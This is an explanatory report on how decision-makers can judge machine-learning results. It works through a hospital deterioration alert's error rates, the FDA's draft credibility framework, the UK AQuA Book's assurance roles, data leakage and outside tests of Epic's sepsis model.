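# Validation, documentation and standards for machine-learning results used by non-specialist decision-makers

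## What a decision-maker receives and how it can be wrong

In statistics and machine learning, validation means gathering evidence that a model or analysis is accurate and reliable enough for its intended use, meaning the decision, population, setting and user that its makers or buyers have in mind. In machine learning, a program works out its rules from past examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Documentation is the record that lets people who did not build a model judge it. Technical standards set out in advance what the evidence and the record should contain.

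Banks use machine learning to estimate who will default, hospitals to identify patients at risk, and governments to forecast demand for services. The analytics result may be a score, forecast, classification, estimate or written finding. The credit committee, hospital manager or minister who receives it must use it to make a decision and is accountable for that decision, usually without being a specialist in the method.

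### From data to action

A hospital might buy software to warn staff when a patient on an ordinary ward is about to deteriorate, meaning that the patient will die or need intensive care within the next 24 hours. Nurses and laboratory machines supply the patient's pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood test results. The model turns these into a score, say from 0 to 100. When the score passes a threshold, an alert appears on a nurse's phone, and the nurse goes to the bedside, calls a doctor, or carries on with something more urgent.

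By then other people have made choices that the number does not show. The developer, who builds the model, chose which past patients it learned from, which measurements it uses and which event counts as deterioration. Those choices differ between products that do the same job. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2024 paper, compared six such scores at seven hospital campuses in the northeastern United States. One of them, eCART, gives heavy weight to a patient's highest breathing rate and lowest blood pressure over the previous 24 hours. None of the other five uses either of those 24-hour figures.

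The validator tests the model and should be someone other than the developer. The auditor examines the model, or how an organisation manages it, against stated criteria and reports to someone outside the group being examined. There are often two decision-makers: the manager who installed the alert and set the rules for responding to it, and the nurse who responds.

Official guidance uses other names for these roles. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK government's manual on the quality of analysis, has a commissioner who requests the work and accepts it as fit for purpose, an analyst who does it, an assurer who reviews it, and an approver who scrutinises the work of the analyst and the assurer. One person may take several of these roles on a quick job, but never both analyst and assurer. US bank regulators put less weight on organisational structure. The Federal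 Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review, and describes "effective challenge" as criticism from people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Under the same guidance, internal auditors generally judge whether the controls are rigorous and do not repeat the validator's tests.

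Buying a model can leave one of these posts empty. A bank that buys from a vendor may never receive the code, the data or the method, as the Federal Reserve acknowledges. Hospitals have had the same problem with the Epic Deterioration Index, an alert from the company whose record systems covered 48% of US acute-care hospital beds in 2022. When *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* appeared, no journal had published or peer-reviewed the index's development study. Outside researchers had tested the index, with mixed results, but a hospital that neither read their work nor tested the index on its own patients had to rely on the developer's claims.

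### Models that run every day and analyses done once

The alert produces many results from one model. Each patient on the ward either deteriorates within a day or does not, so after some months the hospital can count the alert's successes and failures. Other results come from a single piece of work, such as a costing of a new benefit, an expert report for a court, or a hospital's own study of whether night staffing affects deaths. These have no error rate of their own. The costing, for example, produces one number, and the minister decides long before anyone knows the true cost. Confidence in such a result has to come from the data, the assumptions and the steps of the reasoning.

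Much official analysis falls between these extremes. Some models run once a year, and some serve several departments for related but different purposes. The Government Analysis Function advises people checking repeat runs to concentrate on version control and on each run's data and settings. If someone wants to reuse work on a new problem, it advises checkers to confirm that the original method and assumptions are still suitable. Familiar calculations also go wrong. The Department for Education's quality assurance missed an error in its school funding allocations for 2024-25, and the department commissioned an outside review to find out why.

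One-off analyses now include AI-written text. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) point out in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that readers may take fluent, confident prose as a sign of credibility whether or not anything supports it. They argue that a citation gives a reader real access to the basis of a claim only if the reader can establish whether the source supports that specific claim, understand why the system selected it, and challenge the output if it does not hold up. They offer this as a principle, not a scoring method, so it does not include a pass mark that a court or ministry could apply.

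### Counting the alert's hits and misses

Suppose the hospital follows 10,000 patients, counting each patient once, and 200 of them deteriorate. The outcome looks like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deteriorates | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Patient does not deteriorate | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 8,820 of 9,800, or 90%. Both measures group patients by their actual outcome, which the nurse who receives an alert does not yet know. The nurse needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are true cases, which is 160 of 1,140, or 14%. About six in seven alerts are false, even though the supplier can truthfully advertise 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

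This is because healthy patients outnumber deteriorating ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces many alerts. The positive predictive value changes with that ratio, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With 400 deteriorations among the 10,000 patients, it would be 25%; with 100, it would be about 7%. Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is misleading here. The alert classifies 8,980 patients correctly, or 89.8%, whereas a model that never raised an alert would be 98% accurate.

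AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the model's scores rank patients, without using a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains 200 × 9,800, or 1.96 million, such pairs. In 72% of them, only the patient who deteriorated had an alert, so the model ranked the pair correctly. In 2%, only the other patient had an alert, so the model ranked the pair incorrectly. In the remaining 26%, both patients were on the same side of the threshold, and the table does not show which had the higher score. The AUC could therefore be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98. A supplier who quotes only an AUC has not given the number of missed patients or false alarms, which depend on the threshold.

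Real alerts perform much like the invented one, but the figures depend on whether one counts observations or hospital stays. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, eCART at its moderate-risk threshold had a sensitivity of 52.2%, a specificity of 97.2% and a positive predictive value of 17.3% for single observations of a patient. Counted by whole hospital stay, the same score at the same threshold raised alerts in 73,761 of 362,926 stays and caught 13,989 of the 16,693 in which the patient deteriorated, giving a sensitivity of 84%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 19%. Sensitivity is higher and specificity lower by stay because a stay contains many observations and one high score is enough to produce an alert, so a supplier could honestly quote a sensitivity of either 52% or 84%.

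The more elaborate methods were also not always better in this comparison. NEWS, a points score that staff can add up without a computer, caught 14,055 of the deteriorating patients, slightly more than eCART, but it raised alerts in 115,301 stays. The Epic index caught fewer than NEWS and raised more alerts.

### Five places where a result fails

A result can mislead at any point between the question and the action:

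- Wrong question: the model predicts one thing and the decision turns on another.
- Poor data: if staff copy the last breathing rate forward, the model scores the patient as she was hours ago.
- A flawed test: the figures come from a trial that made the model look better or worse than it is.
- A changed setting: the Epic index had an AUC of 0.856 at one of the seven campuses and 0.727 at another.
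- A misread output: a manager hears "80% sensitivity" and concludes that 80% of alerts are right.

A wrong question is easy to miss because every calculation may be correct. The Government Analysis Function separates verification, which checks that an analysis is free of errors and meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it suits its purpose. A deterioration alert can pass verification but fall short on validation, because it predicts who will get worse, while the manager paying for it wants fewer deaths. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of existing reviews, found that these scores separate high-risk from low-risk patients moderately well to well, but that evidence of better patient outcomes was limited and inconsistent. A good prediction also does not show what to change. The UK Statistics Authority's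 *Ethical considerations in the use of Machine Learning for research and statistics* warns that most machine-learning predictions are not causal. For example, patients on extra oxygen may deteriorate more often, but taking the oxygen away would not help them.

Tests can also have subtle flaws. Clinicians at the seven campuses could already see the Epic index, so a doctor who moved a patient to intensive care partly because of a high score would have made that score count as a correct prediction. The researchers found similar results at campuses with and without alerts on mobile devices, which makes a large distortion less likely. The bias can also make the model look worse than it is, because an alert that brings a doctor to the bedside in time counts as a false alarm if the patient then recovers on the ward.

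### Three grounds for relying on a result

A non-specialist can justify relying on a result by checking it, by trusting a named person who checked it, or by trusting an institution that enforces checks.

A decision-maker can directly check a model's reasoning or its behaviour. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust based on the first intrinsic and trust based on the second extrinsic. Laypeople mostly cannot assess the reasoning, and the UK Statistics Authority advises analysts that decision-makers are unlikely to gain from seeing the inner workings of an algorithm. Behaviour is easier for them to check. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes esoteric statements, whose truth an outsider cannot assess, from exoteric ones, which an outsider can assess immediately or later. A statement about how a model handles missing values is esoteric, but any clerk can look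 up on Wednesday whether the patient in bed 12 went to intensive care on Tuesday. With lists of alerts and transfers, the clerk can fill in the four cells of the table. This requires access to outcomes, time to wait for them, and enough cases. If 20 patients on a ward deteriorated and the alert caught 16, the observed sensitivity is again 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anything from about 58% to 92%.

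More often the decision-maker relies on somebody else's check. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that this is rational, because a layperson may lack the evidence for a claim, and may be unable even to follow it, yet have good reason to think that an expert carried out the necessary inquiry. The chain of trust can pass through several people, but it has to end with someone who has the evidence. A hospital fails to meet this condition when the manager trusts the IT director, who trusts the salesman, who trusts a brochure, and nobody in the chain has tested the alert on real patients.

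Hardwig was pessimistic about a layperson's ability to tell good experts from bad, because questioning exposes only the more obvious quacks and asking other experts extends the dependence on experts. Goldman is more hopeful and lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track record. None is conclusive. A well-coached witness can sound better informed than a rival, and agreement adds little when most experts are repeating what a few have said. If forty hospitals buy an alert because a famous hospital did, their purchases add no evidence beyond what the famous hospital knew. Interests and track record are probably the most usable evidence for a manager, since asking who pays the validator and how the validator's earlier verdicts turned out requires no statistics. To trust a validator,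 a manager therefore needs a name, an account of what that person tested and on which data, and some reason to think they would have reported bad news.

The model is a poor substitute for that person. Lange (2025) accepts in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some AI systems may be reliable enough to count as authorities, but argues that their output should add to a user's own reasons rather than replace them, partly because the systems are opaque and lack markers of failure. The model missed 40 patients in the table, so the lack of an alert on the phone is no reason to overrule a nurse who thinks that a patient looks ill.

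Relying on an institution's judgment requires the least work from the individual decision-maker and the most from everyone else. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, attribute public distrust of AI to the lack of a developed regulatory system that would guarantee the trustworthiness of the AI people encounter. Knowles, in Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, adds that documents recording how developers built and tested a system, such as model cards, can help auditors and regulators, but cautions against relying on them to win public trust directly. Trust in an institution is justified only if it has access to the evidence, staff who can understand it, and the power to keep a bad product out of use.

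Regulatory clearance may rest on less evidence than a decision-maker assumes. The US Food and Drug Administration classes software that warns staff of patient deterioration as a medical device. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* cites a review of 521 of the agency's authorisations for AI devices, which found that only ten were for critical care, about half of them early warning scores. The review criticised the agency for the lack of peer-reviewed assessment and for accepting products as equivalent to older devices that used no AI. A manager who relies on such a clearance knows that the product resembles one already on the market, but still has to ask how many deteriorating patients it misses.

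## Stating the decision and how much proof it needs

How many errors a hospital can tolerate depends on what staff do when the alert appears. Before anyone tests the model, the hospital should therefore write down its intended use in one sentence: who acts, on whom, when, and what they would do without the result. For the deterioration alert, the sentence could be:

> When an alert appears for an adult on a general ward, the nurse responsible for that patient goes to the bedside within 15 minutes and takes a full set of observations, instead of waiting for the next four-hourly round.

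Each part of this statement affects what has to be tested. "An adult on a general ward" excludes children and intensive care patients, so good results from those groups are not evidence for this use. "Within 15 minutes" means the hospital has to check whether nurses can get there in that time. The last clause supplies the comparison, because the alert is only worth having if it finds patients sooner than the rounds do. "The tool supports clinical decision-making" would specify none of this, and no test could prove it wrong.

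The same form works for a one-off analysis. A minister might use a costing, rather than last year's spending scaled up, to choose between two versions of a benefit before the March budget. An error that adds the same amount to both versions does no harm if the minister only needs to know which is cheaper, but it matters a great deal if the Treasury will also use the costing to set a budget.

### The FDA's credibility framework

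The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a way of getting from a statement of use to a level of proof. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
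2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's role and scope in answering that question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for showing that the model is credible in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The question comes first and does not mention the model. In one of the agency's two invented examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so every participant in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company now wants to send low-risk participants home, so the question is which participants are low-risk and do not need to stay. The context of use adds that a model will sort participants using their laboratory values and other characteristics, and that the choice will rest on the model alone.

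Model risk combines two ratings that the company makes separately. Model influence is the weight of the model's evidence relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is the severity and probability of a bad outcome if the decision is wrong. For Drug A, model influence is high because the decision is based on the model alone, and decision consequence is high because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from help. The model risk is therefore high.

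Drug B, the other example, comes in vials, and a camera system checks how full each one is. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the factory also measures a sample from every batch by other means. This independent check makes the model's influence low, which reduces the risk to medium without any improvement to the model.

The framework is still a draft, and its recommendations are not binding. The US health department's database lists it as a draft issued in January 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the agency drew on experience with more than 500 submissions containing AI components between 2016 and 2023 for the framework. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the departure of senior officials, including the commissioner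 and the chief AI officer, had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. A search for a final version should cover both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence", the term the FDA (2026) now uses instead.

A ward alert is a medical device, so this draft would not govern it even if finalised, but the reasoning still applies. The FDA adapted the draft's first three steps from an engineering standard for medical devices, and its device regulators are considering something similar for generative AI, which produces text or images. Reuter (2026) reported in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* that the agency published a discussion paper in August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the paper's two axes as how independently a device acts and how consequential an incorrect output would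 be. The chamber, whose members include device manufacturers, supports that structure but wants the agency to refine it.

### The same alert in two uses

Suppose the hospital first uses the alert as a prompt to check the patient, as in the sentence above. Later it considers a standing order telling staff to give intravenous fluids and antibiotics to every patient with an alert, and to nobody else, without waiting for a doctor. The software and its error rates are the same in both cases. Among 10,000 patients, it raises 160 true alerts and 980 false ones, and misses 40 patients.

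| | Prompt to look | Sole trigger for treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which patients should a nurse see before the next round? | Which patients should get fluids and antibiotics now? |
| Other evidence | Routine rounds and the nurse's own examination | None |
| Model influence | Low | High |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | Medium | High |
| Effect of 980 false alerts | 980 unnecessary visits | 980 unnecessary treatments |
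| Effect of 40 misses | Patients wait for the next round | Patients go untreated |

The FDA's method rates the consequence of a wrong answer to the question, however the model is used. Leaving a deteriorating patient unseen can be fatal, so the consequence can't be rated low for the prompt, even though a wasted visit takes only a few minutes. The prompt gets a lower risk rating only because nurses continue their rounds and examine the patient themselves.

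That protection can disappear without any change to the software. If the ward cuts its rounds from every four hours to every eight because it relies on the alert, the model's influence rises, and the hospital should repeat the assessment. The same applies if nurses start treating the lack of an alert as a sign that a patient is well.

The ratings also depend on who makes them. The FDA accepts that they require expertise and judgment, and it encourages companies to discuss them with the agency before testing starts. A hospital has no regulator to consult about how it chooses to use an alert, so someone other than the alert's sponsor should confirm the rating. Bank regulators ask for a similar judgment, which they call materiality, and some laws define a high-risk category that an internal rating cannot override.

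### Fixing the pass marks first

Pass marks, which the FDA calls performance acceptance criteria, belong in the plan at step 4. The agency wants stricter criteria for high-risk models but gives no figures, so the decision-maker has to derive the figures from the decision.

For the prompt, the hospital could start with how much time its nurses have. If they can spare 200 hours for extra visits to these 10,000 patients and each visit takes ten minutes, they can answer 1,200 alerts. Senior clinicians might add that an alert that catches fewer than 70% of deteriorating patients is not worth the disruption. Based on the comparison in the intended-use sentence, the hospital could also require that at least half of the true alerts come an hour or more before a routine round would have raised concern.

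The system raises 1,140 alerts, so it meets the first mark. It caught 160 of 200 cases, a sensitivity of 80%, and the true figure could plausibly be anything from about 74% to 85%. Even the bottom of that range is above the 70% mark. A trial on one ward with only 20 cases could show the same 80% and still leave the hospital unsure whether the system had passed, so the plan has to say how many cases the trial needs. The supplier's figures can't show whether the system meets the third mark, because they don't include when each alert came or when the nurses made their rounds.

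Treatment needs a different calculation. Suppose that early treatment prevents serious harm in one in ten of the patients who need it, and causes serious harm in one in 50 of those who do not. The standing order would then prevent serious harm in 16 patients and cause it in about 20. It would break even if the proportion of alerts that are true, *p*, satisfied *p*/10 = (1 − *p*)/50, which makes *p* one in six, or about 17%. The alert's positive predictive value is 14%, which is too low. Statisticians compare benefits and harms in this way with a measure called net benefit. The harm rates here are invented, and a real hospital would have to get them from clinical studies, but without such figures nobody can say whether 14% is good enough.

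The main reason to set the pass marks in advance is that the same results can be reported in several ways, some more flattering than others. For example, eCART's sensitivity was much higher when measured per hospital stay than per single observation. A hospital that had not specified the unit could choose the higher figure and believe its test was fair. The plan should also specify the alert threshold, the patients, the dates and who will count the outcomes.

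When a person acts on a model's output, the FDA wants the evaluation to cover the person and the model together. If nurses reach only half of the 160 patients with true alerts in time, the alert helps 80 of the 200 deteriorating patients, or 40%, even though its sensitivity is 80%.

Plans sometimes have to change. For example, a flu outbreak during a trial could fill the wards with unusual patients, and it might be sensible to extend the trial. Step 6 allows such changes if the report describes them, so that readers can ask whether the people who made them had already seen the results.

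A model that falls short at step 7 may still be usable. The company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, put controls around the model, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the context of use. The hospital could take the first option by requiring a doctor's assessment before treatment, which would make the failed trigger close to a prompt again. This would reduce the model's influence only if the doctor has time to disagree with it.

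### Checks in proportion to the stakes

In August 2012 the UK Department for Transport announced that FirstGroup had won the franchise to run trains on the West Coast main line. Virgin Trains, which already ran the service, challenged the decision in court. In October the department cancelled the competition after finding serious errors in its own work that weak checking had missed.

The department had wanted each bidder to provide a loan facility as security in case revenue fell short, and had used a model to help set the amount. An inquiry led by Sam Laidlaw, a businessman on the department's board, found that the model's figures wrongly left out inflation, which made the amounts far too low. Officials had also departed from the method they had described to bidders. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more.

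Sir Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's most senior official, later reviewed the quality assurance of models across government. A working group set up after that review wrote the first edition of the AQuA Book, published in 2015. The Government Analysis Function published the current edition in 2025, which added guidance on AI and other "black box" models whose workings users cannot see.

Earlier UK government advice named three main roles, commissioner, analyst and analytical assurer, and the current edition adds the approver. The commissioner's role begins before the analysis, with a specification that records the question, its context, the limits of the work and the level of assurance the commissioner requires. The analyst then writes a design document setting out the method and the planned checks, so the assurer can test the finished work against it. In a draft chapter of the new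 edition, *Roles and the analytical lifecycle*, the assurer reviews the analyst's own checks, adds others where necessary, reports errors, and confirms to the approver that the work is sound.

Every analysis must have some independent assurance, but the amount varies. The Government Analysis Function lists ten factors to consider, two of which closely resemble the FDA's ratings. Business criticality covers the financial, legal, operational, political and reputational effects of the analysis. Relevance to the decision covers how much the decision depends on this analysis alone. An analysis that is one part of a broad evidence base needs less assurance than one that is the main basis for the decision. An analysis may also need more checking if it is complex, uses a new method or significantly affects the public.

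Simple, low-stakes work may need little more than testing by the analyst, advice from colleagues and a check by someone independent. As risk and complexity grow, outside experts and external auditors also review the work. The simpler checks are still needed, because an eminent reviewer who concentrates on the economics of a franchise model may not notice that one column of figures leaves out inflation, while a colleague who recalculates a few cells by hand might.

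One of the ten factors is the resources available for the analysis and its assurance. Including it is realistic, since no department can check everything exhaustively, but it also gives a hurried department an excuse to skimp on checks that a decision needs. A commissioner can guard against this by agreeing the level of assurance at the start and, if there isn't enough time for it, delaying the decision or relying less on the analysis.

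### Whether prediction suits the decision

A model can meet every pass mark and still be the wrong tool. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examine the use of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what will happen to them. Their examples include COMPAS, a US tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They identified 47 applications in 387 reports, articles and other documents, chose the eight most consequential, and checked them against seven objections from earlier research.

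Some of the objections concern accuracy. The data may record something other than what the decision-maker cares about, such as arrests instead of crimes. The people a model is used on may differ from those in its training data, and many events in people's lives are hard for anyone to predict. Other objections concern fairness and efficiency. Technical adjustments may not remove differences in the model's performance between groups, people may change their behaviour to suit the model, and a proper appeals process uses up much of the money that automation was meant to save.

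Even a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A court may correctly predict that a defendant will miss a hearing, but if she would miss it because she has no transport, paying her bus fare would solve the problem and be better for everyone than jailing her. The court cannot learn this from the model, because the designers asked only who would fail to appear.

Wang and colleagues conclude that any such application should be presumed illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids these flaws. They apply this to the whole category because, they argue, the flaws recur and are hard to fix with better technology. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) takes a more procedural approach. It provides questions that help an organisation consider and record whether a predictive task is legitimate.

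Defenders of prediction reply that these decisions already depend on forecasts. A judge who ignores the risk score still has to guess whether the defendant will return to court, and that guess may be less accurate, less consistent and harder to examine than the score. The fair comparison is therefore with unaided human judgment. Researchers have long made this comparison, and *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites work on parole in Illinois from 1928. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than people on average. People did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

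This is a strong reply to anyone who rejects a model merely because it makes mistakes, but it does not show that a particular product is better than the people it would replace. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found COMPAS no more accurate than people recruited online with little or no expertise in criminal justice. The comparison can also be hard to make. A court, for example, learns whether the defendants it released came back, but not whether those it detained would have.

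The reply also doesn't address the bus fare. Comparing who predicts better assumes that prediction is the task, but a person who predicts worse may still be the only one able to notice that a different response would work. Wang and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point, and it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on the developer. Evidence can meet that burden, though more easily for some uses than for others.

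The deterioration alert is one of the easier cases when it only prompts a nurse to visit the patient. The outcome it predicts is close to what the hospital cares about, staff learn within a day whether it happened, patients have no reason to game the score, and the nurse can choose any response. If the alert alone triggers treatment, the nurse no longer has that choice. The hospital should compare the alert with whatever its nurses use now, which may be a points score such as NEWS rather than unaided judgment.

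## Testing a predictive model before it is used

A supplier will probably describe the deterioration alert as "validated". That might mean only that the supplier's own staff tried the model on records they had set aside, or it might mean that several hospitals compared wards with and without the alert. Other tests fall between these two: tests on later patients, tests at other hospitals, a silent run on the buyer's own wards and a live pilot. Tests later in this sequence usually cost more and take longer, but they can expose faults that the earlier ones miss.

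### Held-out data

A model nearly always does well on the records it learned from. A flexible enough model fits chance patterns in those records as well as the patterns that will recur, which statisticians call overfitting. Developers check for this by holding some data back. With 100,000 past hospital stays, they might build the model on 70,000 and test it on the other 30,000. In cross-validation, they divide the data into, say, ten parts, build the model on nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat until every part has served as the test. Both methods are called internal validation, because the patients used for building and testing come from the same population.

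A good result on randomly held-out data is evidence that the model will work on other patients from the same hospitals and years, but the result can still be good for the wrong reason. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays that had an AUC of 0.78 on randomly held-out images. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the type of scanner and the urgency of the request, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. The model had apparently relied more on how the hospital handled its patients than on the bones in the X-rays. A random split could not reveal this, because both parts of the data came from the same scanners.

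### Data leakage

Data leakage happens when a model is developed or tested with information it would not have in real use. Suppose clerks add a diagnosis code to each patient's record after discharge, and the developer of an alert for deteriorating patients feeds every field of the old records into the model. In the test, the alert catches 160 of 200 deteriorating patients. If 60 of those were caught only because of the code, the alert will catch only 100 on a live ward, where the code has not yet been added, and its sensitivity will fall from 80% to 50%. Testing on held-out records doesn't reveal the problem, because they contain the code too.

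Leakage can also come from the way developers divide or prepare the data. A patient with four admissions may have three in the training data and one in the test data, so the model is tested on a patient whose other admissions it was trained on. Developers who fill in missing blood results using averages from all the records, including the test records, leak some information from the test data into the training data.

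Specialists often make these mistakes. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) gathered 20 papers that had identified errors in machine-learning research across 17 fields, from radiology to computer security. The errors affected 329 studies. Across the 11 papers that also gave the number of studies they had examined, 297 of 487 studies (61%) were affected. This percentage does not estimate the error rate in science as a whole, because people tend to review a field when they already suspect a problem, and the reviewers counted some other faults alongside leakage.

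Kapoor and Narayanan then reanalysed research on predicting civil wars. Many researchers in that field believed that complex machine-learning models vastly outperformed logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates a probability from a weighted sum of factors. Every paper that reported such an advantage failed to reproduce because of leakage. With the errors corrected, the complex models were not substantially better than decades-old logistic regression models. A foreign ministry that had adopted one of the complex models would have given up an equation its officials could inspect for almost no gain in accuracy.

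None of these errors was visible in the published papers, so a careful reading by the ministry's experts would not have found them. Finding them requires someone outside the development team to rerun the test from the original data. A non-specialist can also ask for a list of the model's inputs showing when staff record each one. A nurse can then point out any input that nobody would know yet when the alert is supposed to appear.

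### Later patients and other hospitals

External validation tests a finished model on data that were not used to build it. The easiest kind uses data from later patients at the same place, and shows whether the model still predicts accurately after changes in treatment and in the people treated.

EuroSCORE, which predicts a heart-surgery patient's risk of dying in hospital, increasingly overstated that risk between 2001 and 2011, according to an analysis of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland cited by Van Calster and colleagues. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the prediction had risen to 7.6% while deaths had fallen to 2.8%, so the predicted risk was 2.7 times the actual rate. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. A surgical team that used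 the score only to rank patients would therefore have noticed little change, but quoting the percentages to patients would have badly misled them.

Testing a model in other places shows how much its performance varies. One model for predicting deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19 had an average AUC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, but its AUC in a new group could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87. On average, about 65 deaths occurred for every 100 the model predicted.

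A model may score lower at a new site because of the patients there rather than a flaw in the model. When researchers tested 104 models of heart disease and stroke on outside data, the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. About a third of the drop arose because the patients in the outside data were more alike, which makes them harder for any model to rank by risk. A buyer should therefore ask how well NEWS, or whatever the ward uses now, performed on the same patients.

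### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, the company behind the deterioration index, released a model to warn staff of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* gives the performance listed on the company's fact sheet as 76% to 83%, equivalent to an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

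Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospitals got a much worse result, an AUC of 0.63, when they examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019 (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. At a score of 6 or more, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Only 183 of the cases it identified were patients who had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have dealt with about 38 alerts for each patient whose care a warning might have improved.

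Part of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which the team considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Timing also mattered, because the tool's first version used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. A score that rises after the order can count as a correct prediction while giving the doctor no new information. The Michigan researchers left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

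In tests at other hospitals, the Epic sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

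Those results describe the original version of the model. Epic released a second version in 2022, built with a different method, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems and ran the original on the same patients for comparison.

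| | Developer's AUC | AUC in outside test | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Version 1, four systems, 2023–25 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Version 2, four systems, 2023–25 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |

Sensitivity is 60% in the lower two rows because the researchers set the threshold at each health system to produce that figure. They also defined sepsis differently from the Michigan researchers in 2021, so only the lower two rows can be compared directly. Those rows show a real improvement, and this time the developer's figures were about right.

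Hospitals still need to be careful with the new version. The threshold that gave 60% sensitivity was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's setting. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the early scores are unreliable without one. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave a usable warning for about 42% of all sepsis patients there, rather than 60%.

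The alerts are also more burdensome than the table suggests, because each hospital stay is counted only once there. The researchers also counted each score separately and checked for sepsis within the next 12 hours. By that measure, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced their number but did not make them more accurate.

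### Silent running

Before showing alerts to nurses, the hospital can run the model on live patients and hide the scores. This tests the model under conditions that do not appear in old records, such as blood results that arrive late or a monitor that sends readings in the wrong format. The hospital can also compare the model with existing practice by logging the time of every hidden alert and every round. It can then check whether at least 80 of the 160 true alerts came an hour or more before a routine round would have raised concern, a pass mark it could not check from the supplier's figures.

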